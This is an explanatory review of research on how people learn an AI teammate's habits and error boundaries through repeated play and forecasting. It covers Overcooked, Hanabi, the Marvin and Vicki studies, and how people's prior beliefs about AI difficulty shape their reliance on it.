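# How people learn an AI teammate's habits and errors through repeated play

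## What is a mental model of an AI teammate, and how is it studied?

People who work or play with the same AI system many times form beliefs about what it usually does, what it does well and where it goes wrong. Researchers in psychology and computer science call these beliefs a mental model. They study mental models of AI mostly in cooperative games and in tasks where an AI recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

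Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had 60 online workers cook alongside computer-controlled chefs in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. In a ring-shaped kitchen, some of these chefs would travel in only one direction for a given part of the job. A person coming the other way kept running into the chef until the person gave way. In a more cramped kitchen, the computer chef always stepped right first when delivering a finished soup, even when a human stood in that corner and the chef could have gone down first. Players worked this out and kept the corner clear. Carroll and colleagues label these remarks as speculation, and they did not measure how many players caught on or how quickly.

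### What a person can know about an agent

A mental model is a person's own inner picture of how some part of the world works, which guides how they deal with it, according to *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (Villareale and Zhu, 2021). Research on human teams extends the idea to teammates. *Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz), a study of pairs of people searching for objects together, includes each teammate's knowledge, goals and capabilities. For an AI teammate, the useful part of the idea is a person's beliefs about how the agent behaves and when it fails. These beliefs do not have to be true. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, first published in 2020) contrasts the mental model, which users form quickly and without noticing, with the conceptual model, an accurate account that experts build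 slowly and on purpose.

The chef's step to the right is a habit, a regular way of acting that may or may not help the team. Travelling clockwise round the ring is also a habit, but it can serve as a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate, such as clockwise or anticlockwise, and works only if both partners follow it. An error boundary separates the cases an AI gets right from the cases it gets wrong.

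A person may know how an agent works, what it will do next, or when it will fail, and knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing the others. In a study by Gero and colleagues, an agent called WordBot gave one-word hints in a guessing game. It drew on a database of common-sense facts, in which Paris is the capital of France and the home of the Eiffel Tower. Someone who knew only this design would expect good hints for "paris", but WordBot gave "city", "usa" and "plant". Conversely, the players who kept out of the chef's corner could predict the chef's next move without knowing how it was trained.

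To predict an AI teammate's failures, a person must predict its next move and also know what the right move would be. In the kitchen, the right move depends on the partner, because a step to the right is a bad move if somebody is standing there.

### When to accept and when to override

The idea of an error boundary is cleanest where the AI gives advice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, set out the situation as a repeating cycle:

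1. The environment supplies an input x, such as a patient's record.
2. The AI recommends an action h(x), which may be wrong.
3. The person accepts the recommendation or overrides it, and makes the final decision.
4. The environment returns a reward, which depends on the decision, on the best action (hidden from the person until then) and on costs such as time.

The reward in the last step allows the person to learn. The team's score is the sum of these rewards over all the cycles.

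Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary as a function f that takes the input and the AI's output and returns true or false:

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

The value is T where the recommendation is correct. The person's mental model is a second function,

m : x′ → {T, F}

where T means that the person trusts the AI on that case. The prime on x′ matters. It stands for the features the person can see, and these need not be the ones the AI uses. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his pills, which the record omits; the AI may track trends in the data that the doctor never looks at. If two cases look identical to the person but differ for the AI, no amount of experience will allow m to match f on both. This simple version of m also treats trust as all or nothing, and Bansal and colleagues note that a fuller one could return a probability and take account of the AI's stated confidence.

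When m and f differ, the person makes one of two mistakes. If m gives T where f gives F, the person accepts a wrong recommendation. If m gives F where f gives T, the person overrides a correct one and loses time or accuracy.

In the game that Bansal and colleagues built to study mental models of an AI teammate, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watch objects pass along an assembly line and decide whether each is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. Accepting it pays 4 cents when Marvin is right and loses 16 cents when Marvin is wrong. Workers can instead press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but pays nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.8. If Marvin is right exactly 80% of the time, a worker who always accepts earns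 nothing on average, the same as a worker who always presses the button. A worker who knows which 20% to override earns an average of 3.2 cents a round. In this example, all the profit comes from knowing when Marvin errs, since knowing only its overall accuracy earns nothing.

### A kitchen and a card game

Overcooked-AI, the research version of the video game Overcooked, puts two cooks in a small grid kitchen. They place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense. A cook can move in four directions, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front. If both try to enter the same square at once, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024), so a cook that does not yield can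 leave both stuck.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that pose different problems. Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Coordination Ring is ring-shaped. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is more efficient than carrying them around it. Both players see the whole kitchen but not each other's plans, and since none of the six actions sends a message, each player has to infer the other's plan from movement.

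Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI because it requires reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions. The 50 cards come in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own.

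On a turn a player does one of three things. A hint points out all the cards of one colour, or all the cards of one rank, in a teammate's hand, and it spends one of the team's eight information tokens. A discard throws a card away and recovers a token. A play puts a card on the table; if that card does not come next in its colour, the team loses one of three lives. (Losing all three scores zero under the published rules, though many researchers count the cards played up to that point, so scores from different studies do not always compare.)

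Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate uses a scarce hint token to point out a single red card, that card can probably be played now. Regular partners turn such inferences into conventions. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) mentions the rule that players discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest, and warns that such rules easily backfire when some players do not follow them.

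### Why self-play produces arbitrary conventions

Many of the agents in these games learned by self-play, in which a training algorithm pairs an agent with a copy of itself and improves their play together over a very large number of games. Self-play was very successful in chess, Go and poker, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success does not carry over to teamwork. When one side's loss is the other's gain, an opponent who plays worse than the agent's training assumed can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner who does something unexpected lowers the score for both.

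Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with ten levers in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull a lever, and both win a point if they choose the same one. If the levers are indistinguishable, strangers succeed one time in ten. Two agents that train together can settle on, say, the seventh lever and win every time, but a pair trained separately may well have settled on the third. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, strangers should both pull it, because it is the only lever that stands out and guessing among the other nine would earn about 0.11 points on average. Self-play, in which agents train with each other, never leads to that choice. It rewards the agents for the score they reach together, regardless of whether an outsider could guess their choice, and they can score 1 by agreeing on any of the other levers.

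The same thing happens in Hanabi, on a larger scale. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with one self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint that meant "discard your first card", and its partner responded by playing its second. An earlier agent, described in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), often used a red or yellow hint to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever card the hint literally pointed to. A human partner cannot deduce this from the rules and can only learn it from experience. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same problem in agents built on language models, where a convention can be internally consistent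 and still be one that no other agent would arrive at independently.

Clashing conventions do not fully explain why agents that trained separately play badly together, at least in the kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten agents separately by self-play in each of five kitchens, then mixed the pairs. Average scores barely changed in Cramped Room (259 points with the training partner, 257 with the others), but fell from 214 to 96 in Coordination Ring. The researchers then repeated the training, this time starting games from situations that had come up when strangers played together. The agents still trained only with themselves, so they could not have developed shared conventions with the others. Yet the score between strangers rose to 198 in Coordination Ring, and the gap nearly closed in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of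 the trouble came from unfamiliar situations. That seems right for Forced Coordination, but a 71-point gap remained in Coordination Ring, which could partly reflect a clash over which way to walk.

If the agent follows a convention, its human partner can learn the rule and play along. If the agent breaks down in situations that its training never covered, the partner has to learn which situations those are and avoid them, which is closer to learning an error boundary. Gessler and colleagues describe this second kind of failure in the 2019 agents. When a human left plates on several counters, the computer chefs stood still in corners, or put the same onion down and picked it up again.

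### Measuring what people have learned

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, and the simplest way to study one is to ask people about it. Gero and colleagues had 11 people talk through their reasoning as they played with WordBot, then had 89 online workers play five or ten rounds and answer a survey. One question was whether WordBot remembers earlier games, which it does not. Villareale and Zhu point out that people are often unaware of their own mental models and that asking questions mid-game disrupts play. They suggest inferring beliefs from records of play instead. In the party game *Hey Robot*, players try to get a smart speaker to say a chosen word without saying it themselves. In a preliminary look at a single session, Villareale and Zhu saw players start with ordinary questions and, after some failures, switch to questions packed with keywords, like web searches. The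 change in wording reveals a new belief about the speaker that the players might never have put into words.

Behaviour can also be ambiguous. A cook whose scores climb over ten games may have learned the partner's habits, or may only have got used to the arrow keys. Bansal and colleagues designed the Marvin game to rule out improvement at the task itself. The computer randomly generates the rule for which objects count as defective, so workers can get better only at judging Marvin, not the objects. This makes the game less realistic, since a doctor who overrides an AI relies on medical knowledge and has no button that returns the right answer.

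A fixed agent is one whose policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) does not change during the study. If the team score rises with a fixed agent, the change must come from the person, because the agent is not learning. The error boundary also stays the same, so the experimenter can compare m with the same f in round 5 and in round 50. With an agent that adjusts to its partner during play, such as the one in *CooT* (2025), a rising score could come from changes in either the agent or the person. A fixed agent may still act differently with different partners, because its actions depend on the state of the kitchen, which the partner helps to create. A person can therefore have an accurate mental model that covers only the situations their own style of play creates.

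Many studies with people use fixed agents but give participants little time to learn them, because these studies test how well an agent plays with a stranger. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested newer Overcooked agents by having 73 participants play one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents. In the 2019 study, each participant met only one type of agent, but Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for every kitchen, so participants met a new agent each time they changed kitchens.

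## How well can people predict an AI's actions and errors?

The simplest way to test someone's mental model of an AI is to show them a situation, ask what the AI will do, and compare their answer with what it does. They can predict either the AI's exact action or only whether it will be correct, and these predictions require different knowledge. For example, someone who cannot name the bird in a photograph can hardly predict which species an AI will name, but they may know from experience that the AI usually fails when the light is bad or a branch hides the bird.

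Asking people whether the AI will succeed on a particular case comes closest to measuring what they know about its error boundary, because each answer gives one value of their mental model m, which the experimenter can compare with the true boundary f. Some researchers instead ask people to estimate a total. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 online workers sixteen sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, the workers estimated how many questions a partner had answered correctly. The partner was a language model for some workers and a person for others. Such estimates can show whether people know that an AI is better at one topic than another. But a worker could correctly estimate that the AI got nine of twelve questions right without knowing which three it got wrong.

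The accuracy of people's forecasts means little without a baseline. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who always predicts that it will be right scores 80% without knowing where it fails. In games, a good player can also predict a good agent just by working out the best move. Forecasts therefore best test how well a person understands the agent when it does something that a sensible person would not.

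### Forecasting the answers of a vision model

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested how well people could predict the behaviour of Vicki, a 2016 model that takes a photograph and a question in English and picks one of 1,000 possible answers. When asked the colour of a small object, Vicki tended to give the dominant colour of the whole picture. When asked whether it was raining, it often answered "no" whatever the picture showed.

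Each worker on Mechanical Turk saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 photographs. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from the list of 1,000. In the exact-answer task the researchers paired the questions with random photographs, so a worker might have to predict what colour Vicki would give for an umbrella that was not there. For the first 50 photographs, workers in the feedback group learned after each prediction what Vicki had actually done. Nobody received feedback on the other 50, which the researchers used to score the workers.

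| Share of forecasts correct | Will Vicki be right? | What will Vicki answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the same forecast every time | 58.3% | 13.4% |
| Giving Vicki's commonest answer to that question | – | 31.4% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback on 50 photographs | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Without feedback, workers predicting whether Vicki would answer correctly did only four points better than someone who always said "right". With feedback, they gained 13 points on that task and 30 on predicting Vicki's exact answers. Part of the larger gain came from narrowing down the options. Vicki usually answered "What time is it?" with something like "daytime", and workers who had seen this stopped guessing clock times. Workers with feedback also did about 20 points better than always guessing Vicki's most common answer to each question, so they must have learned something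 about how its answers varied from picture to picture.

The evidence for these percentages is limited. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports the same averages and had 28 people in the feedback comparison, or about seven for each combination of task and feedback. The test photographs also came with the same question the worker had just practised on, so the gains may not carry over to other questions.

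The 2017 version also tested 88 people on a much wider mix of questions, without letting them become familiar with Vicki first. They correctly predicted whether Vicki would succeed or fail 59.9% of the time, slightly worse than if they had always predicted success (61.5%), because they expected Vicki to succeed far more often than it did. When successes and failures are weighted equally, they scored 54.2%, compared with 50% for always predicting success, so they knew only a little about where Vicki fails.

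The researchers also tried to predict Vicki's failures automatically, for comparison with the human scores. A simple rule based on Vicki's confidence in its top answer was right 60% of the time. A small neural network that used the probabilities of all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time after training on tens of thousands of examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw no conclusion about people and machines from this, and the comparison would be unfair because the workers had 50 examples and never saw the probabilities. But some of Vicki's errors were predictable in principle, and the workers still missed them.

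In other groups, workers saw an explanation alongside each photograph. One was a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five likeliest answers, without the answers themselves, and two others were heat maps of the parts of the picture that counted most towards the answer. None of them made a significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) similarly found that heat maps of the objects on the screen were no more useful than plain screenshots for predicting a computer player's next move in Pac-Man.

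Practice scores can also make a worse training method look better. In the 2017 version, some workers trained on groups of 4 to 16 photographs to which Vicki had given the same answer, and had to guess that answer. They got 68.7% right during training, against 49.3% for workers who trained on single photographs. When later tested on single photographs, they got 41.6% right, against 51.1% for the other workers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think that looking for what a group had in common drew attention away from the details of each picture.

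### Predicting moves in games

Each action a game agent takes changes the situation it faces next. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a small strategy game in which a tank sits in the middle of a map with an object in each of the four quarters. Every turn, the tank must attack one of the objects. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damaging friends or taking damage. The agent had trained over 30,000 games by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to more points. The 124 participants, students who did not study computer science, predicted the tank's target at 14 successive decisions. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

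After each forecast, every participant saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw heat maps of the features that most affected the agent's estimates, a third also saw bars showing the points the agent's network predicted from each source, and a fourth saw both the heat maps and the bars.

How accurately people predicted the agent's action depended almost entirely on the decision. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people who were given no explanations were right. At two others, where the agent faced several similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group did worse than random guessing. At another, 77% of participants were wrong, many because they expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening a friend or had the least health left.

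Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a group that scores lower must share a wrong idea about the agent. In this game, participants seem to have expected the agent to use sound tactics, as a reasonable commander would, and they predicted wrongly when it did not.

Nor did they get better at it. Anderson and colleagues found no sign of learning over the 14 decisions in any group, although everyone saw the right answer each time. They mention that 14 decisions may be too few. The difference from Vicki probably also has to do with repetition, since Vicki's workers met the same question 50 times in a row, while the strategy game kept changing the map. (Later sections take up how quickly people learn and which errors they can learn.)

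Forecasts are harder to score when an agent has more possible moves. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) used a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares and four in a row to win. Its 86 participants, again students from outside computer science, watched an agent play three games against different opponents and then forecast four of its moves in a new game. A random choice among 36 squares is right about 3% of the time. On the four forecasts, 10, 3, 3 and 80 participants were right. The last move won the game, so almost anyone who knew the rules could predict it.

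Counting only exact hits suggests that on the second and third forecasts people did no better than chance. But 62% of them had named the same wrong square on the second, and the agent's own network ranked that square among its best four. On the third, 44% named a square that the agent took at the fourth. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore propose giving partial credit, according to how highly the agent itself rated the square the person named. One version is the loss in value,

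LV = V(â) − V(a),

where â is the agent's move, a is the person's forecast, and V is the agent's estimate of its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. On the first forecast the agent's best square had a value of 0.2118 and the next best 0.2009, so someone who named the second-best square lost only about 0.011. On the second forecast the same kind of miss cost about 0.043, four times as much. The first decision was nearly a toss-up for the agent, and a near miss there is hardly a misunderstanding.

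Partial credit is fairer to the forecaster, but it again rewards skill at the game. The agent rates strong squares highly, so a good player can get most of the credit by naming sensible moves, without having noticed anything about this particular agent. Forecasts of a player that makes strange but regular mistakes would better separate knowledge of the agent from skill at the game, as the questions about umbrellas did for Vicki when there were none.

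Koujalgi and colleagues also compared eight groups with different combinations of explanations. The only significant difference was on the first forecast, where people who saw one particular pair of charts named worse squares than the others did. This could easily be chance, since there were many comparisons and the result was modest (p = 0.04). They rescored the forecasts from the 2019 strategy game with partial credit and again found no difference between the groups.

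### What people say about an agent

Questionnaires and interviews can reveal beliefs that a single forecast can't, such as whether people think an agent remembers earlier games. But people who describe an agent better may not predict its actions better. At the end of the strategy game session, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation wrote descriptions that were graded significantly higher than those of people who had seen neither, but their forecasts were no better. At three decisions, people who had seen both were the least accurate group and people who had seen neither were the most accurate, perhaps because seeing both gave people too much information to weigh.

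People can learn something true about how an agent works that does little to help them predict its next action. This agent's network greatly overestimated the danger of damaging its own side, because during training it sometimes attacked at random, friends included, and its estimates still reflected that risk after the random attacks had stopped. Eight participants noticed the flaw, all from groups that had seen the bars. Knowing about it was of little use for prediction, since the trained agent seems never to have attacked a friend unless it had no other target.

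Gero and colleagues used both methods on WordBot, the hint-giving agent. They took 100 remarks about the agent from the think-aloud sessions and sorted them by theme. The largest group, 18 remarks, was about unexpected moves. One player was baffled to get both "chill" and "hectic" as hints for the same word. Such moves made players form a view of the agent, and many revised it when they saw the target word. One had assumed that WordBot gave only synonyms, then learned that it also gave opposites.

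Players interpreted strange hints differently. Some defended WordBot even when looking back over a game with plainly useless hints, assuming they had missed the connection. Others blamed it immediately and were slow to see that they had misread a hint. Asking players to think aloud captures these reactions as they happen, which a survey at the end cannot do, but it captures only what players put into words and doesn't measure accuracy.

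The online survey gave a rough measure of how well players understood WordBot. Players rated statements about it, and the half who had won less often gave higher ratings than the other half to the claims that WordBot adjusts its hints to wrong guesses (4.6 against 3.9) and remembers earlier games (4.4 against 3.6). WordBot rarely adjusts its hints this way and never remembers earlier games. The stronger players were mostly unsure or doubtful about these claims, so their advantage was in attributing fewer abilities to WordBot.

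Gero and colleagues could not tell whether these beliefs helped people win, because they could not control who won. A person with a talent for word association may win more and have less reason to wonder what the agent remembers. People who had played ten games gave much the same answers as people who had played five.

Players' ratings of WordBot's knowledge are the closest measure of whether they had learned where it makes errors, and by that measure they had learned little. The researchers counted 35% of its hints as bad when the target was a place, but only 11% when it was food. Yet the weaker players rated its knowledge of both subjects 4.8, and the winners rated it 4.2 for places and 4.4 for food. Gero and colleagues suggest that people had not seen enough of WordBot to tell the difference. With at most ten target words spread over several subjects, a player would have seen only a few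 hints about either.

### Reading beliefs from play

Villareale and Zhu suggest inferring people's beliefs about an AI from records of play. They argue that games suit this method because failure in a game is harmless. In medicine or lending, people stick to what they know is safe, so researchers have little behaviour to interpret. A player who asks a smart speaker an odd question to see what happens reveals much more about their beliefs.

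In their session of *Hey Robot*, the party game with the speaker, they also noted who players blamed after a failed round. Some said the AI was bad at understanding them. Others thought they could have asked the question differently, and these players seemed to learn more about what the speaker responds to. This is a first impression from one session, but it fits the think-aloud study, where what people learned from a failure also depended on whose fault they thought it was.

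*I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is* (Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu, 2022) followed the process more closely in a drawing game called iNNk. One player draws a secret word, and a partner has to guess it before a neural network does. Because the network is an opponent, players have a reason to look for its weaknesses. Ten pairs of students each played three matches, and the researchers linked every drawing to the network's guesses, the result and any comments the players made about the AI.

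Some pairs built on what they had found earlier. One noticed that the network had trouble when the canvas held several drawings, inferred that it looks at the overall shape, and then tried to disrupt it with upside-down drawings and extra shapes. Other pairs started afresh each time. One first thought that the network picks up simple shapes, then that it looks at the middle of the canvas, then at the corners, and finally that it was learning the pair's strategies.

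People's play was only loosely related to their beliefs about the network. In one pair who had played the same rounds together, one person concluded that the network narrows down its guesses with a measure of confidence, while the other kept their initial opinion. Their drawings alone would not have revealed this difference. Another pair won several rounds in a row with very simple drawings and decided that the network had learned from realistic pictures, but it had been trained on 40 million hand-drawn sketches. A third pair identified the training data correctly after losing a round, because the network had recognised a motorcycle that looked nothing like one.

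When a pair thought a strategy was working, the researchers also asked them to drop it before the next match, to keep them exploring. This made play more varied, so a new style of drawing did not always reflect a new belief. Villareale and colleagues did not set out to measure accuracy, and the study is better evidence of how people revise their ideas than of how accurate those ideas are.

### Prediction and reliance

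A team's results depend on how people act on their predictions, and people can predict an AI well but still rely on it badly if they do not weigh the cost of the errors they expect. In the Marvin game, accepting a wrong recommendation costs 16 cents and accepting a right one earns only 4. Suppose a worker correctly judges that Marvin has a 70% chance of being right on a certain kind of object. The best forecast is that Marvin will be right, but accepting its recommendations on those objects loses an average of 2 cents a round. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test whether workers who forecast Vicki well would also work well with it, and they name that as a next step.

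For the same reason, researchers cannot infer what people believe about an AI just from whether they rely on it. A worker may override Marvin despite thinking it is probably right, because that probability is too low to justify accepting its recommendation. In a hospital or an office, someone may accept a recommendation they doubt because checking it takes too long.

A good score does not prove understanding either. If Marvin were right 95% of the time, a worker who accepted every answer would earn an average of 3 cents a round without knowing where the errors lie. A worker who knew every error in advance would earn 3.8 cents. Their total earnings would look similar, and they would act differently only in the one round in twenty where Marvin is wrong. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at those rounds separately or also ask workers for forecasts.

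## What do people assume about an AI before they have seen it fail?

People have beliefs about an AI before they have watched it do anything. Some come from ordinary software, which does arithmetic and looks up facts without mistakes. Others come from experience with people, who tend to fail at hard problems before they fail at easy ones.

### Expecting more of a machine than of a person

The trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, run in January 2023, measured these starting beliefs by never telling a third of the workers how many questions their partner had got right. On average, these workers expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions in each set of 12, and an AI to beat them by 3.0.

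The other workers saw the true scores after every set. Kelly and colleagues chose language models (versions of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, both since superseded) that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so anyone judging only by results would have rated them alike. After 16 sets, workers still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

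To describe what the workers believed, the researchers borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to work out from test results how able the students are and how hard the questions are. In its simplest form, the number of correct answers that person i gives on problem set j is

x = f(aᵢ − dⱼ),

where a is the person's ability, d is the difficulty of the set, and f turns the difference, with some random noise, into a whole number from 0 to 12. Kelly and colleagues fitted the same formula to the workers' estimates of their partners. There, a is the ability a worker attributes to the partner, and d is how hard the worker thinks the questions are for that partner.

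The study first tested whether workers thought of a partner as having one general ability or a separate one for each topic (history of art, video games, cities and maths). Assuming separate abilities fitted workers' estimates better for both human and AI partners. But workers assumed that an AI's abilities were much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the real scores were similarly correlated in both. After one round with the weaker AIs, workers lowered their estimates on all four topics. Their first estimates for maths and video games had been too low on average, so lowering them made them less accurate.

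The researchers also tested how much workers based their estimates of a partner on themselves. Estimates of another person best fit a model in which workers started from their own ability, adjusted it up or down, and assumed that the questions were as hard for the partner as for themselves. Estimates of an AI fit slightly better with a model in which workers didn't base them on themselves at all. When workers without feedback thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they expected less of a human partner but about the same of an AI.

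### Carrying human difficulty over to an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people consider how hard a problem is for humans when they judge an AI, though less than when they judge a person. They collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) solved 82% of them, against 67% for the adults. It failed about as often on problems that almost all the adults solved as on problems that almost none did.

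911 online participants each estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, before seeing any of its answers to them. Their average estimate was 80%, almost exactly its actual success rate. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when its success rate was about the same at every difficulty level.

Another 222 participants forecast the answers of a randomly chosen person, and difficulty affected their forecasts about twice as much as it affected forecasts for ChatGPT. People may only half believe that what is hard for humans is also hard for an AI, or they may think the AI is so good at maths that difficulty matters less. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, forecasts fell with difficulty about as gently as they did for ChatGPT. So people may have been treating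 ChatGPT much like a very good student.

Treating an AI as a student also affects what people conclude from its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 10%. The weak student is six times as likely to fail an easy problem (30% against 5%) but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 40%), so failing an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability. Similarly, solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability (60% against 10%), but solving an easy one is weak evidence (95% against 70%).

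This reasoning is sound for students. It goes wrong for an AI if the observer has the wrong idea of which problems are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as

δ̃ = λδᴴ + (1 − λ)δᴬ,

where δᴴ is the difficulty for humans, δᴬ is the difficulty for the AI, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the person projects one onto the other. At λ = 1, the person judges the AI entirely by human standards.

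To test this, they asked participants to forecast ChatGPT's answer to one hard problem, showed them its result on a different problem, and let them revise the forecast. As predicted, forecasts rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. Ten extra points of difficulty changed the revision by about 1.6 percentage points after a success but only 0.8 after a failure.

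These problems were all maths. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across subjects, using questions from 79 tests that include law, literature and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 responses, mostly to such pairs.

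In BERT's predictions of how people generalise, a wrong answer in chemistry makes people doubt answers about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy doesn't change what they expect in arithmetic. People are also more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (a predicted 46% chance) than after a right one (32%). For example, if a model gets a basic question about colour wrong, people are likely to doubt it on complex chemistry, but a right answer barely raises their expectations.

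This seems to conflict with Kelly and colleagues' finding that workers expected an AI to be about equally good at different subjects. But those workers had much more evidence, since they learned their partner's score on 12 questions at a time rather than seeing one answer about a television programme.

### Why an uneven AI misleads people

These inferences fail when an AI is strong on hard tasks but weak on some easy ones, because difficulty no longer predicts success. People will trust it too much on easy problems after seeing it solve a hard one, and too little on hard problems after seeing it fail an easy one. Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can even give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic. Users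 of the second may conclude that it can do all maths, and get more wrong answers as a result.

The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models by comparing each model's answers with what people would expect of it. GPT-4 matched expectations best when users were willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong. It came last when mistakes were so serious that users needed to be 99% sure the model was right, because people became overconfident about the most capable model. However, the scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations were BERT's predictions, not people's judgements of these models.

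Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience corrects the mistake. For each of 60 maths problems, 30 from an easy set and 30 from a hard one, 117 participants chose whether to give the problem to a person or to an AI. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of both. After each choice, participants learned whether the solver they had picked was right. They then chose a solver for ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was a person for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

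Half the participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Of these, 55% made the best choice and 34% chose the AI for everything. The others saw the same AI as a nameless "black box", and 73% of them made the best choice while 15% chose the AI for everything. Some of these errors can be explained without projection, because the gap between 66% and 78% is hard to notice in 30 problems, especially for someone who soon stopped giving easy problems to people and so never saw how well they did. But that applies equally to both groups, so the difference between them supports the idea that a more human presentation encourages people to judge an AI by human standards.

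People also react to how strange an error is. In another experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read real exchanges in which Dewey, an AI chatbot on a parenting website, had misunderstood the question. All the answers were useless, but some were less reasonable than others. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes lowered their opinion of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the others did. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Few parents in either group went on to use it, about 6 of those who saw the less reasonable mistakes and 15 of the others.

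### Do mistakes on easy tasks put people off more?

If people treat mistakes on easy tasks as especially bad signs, they should be less willing to use an AI that makes them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams, from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a branch or similar complication. The researchers arranged for it to fail one, three or five times, either always on the simplest diagrams or always on the most complex ones.

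Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Since the bid decides only whether they buy, not the price, they do best to bid what the chance is worth to them. A risk-neutral person who expects the tool to succeed with probability p should bid 50p cents.

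Anthis and colleagues registered four hypotheses before collecting the data.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors lead to lower bids | Supported: 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | Not supported: 23 against 25 cents (p = 0.16) |
| That difference is larger after several errors than after one | Not supported |
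| Errors on easy tasks are at least as bad as two extra errors on hard tasks | Supported for three easy errors against five hard ones, but not for one against three |

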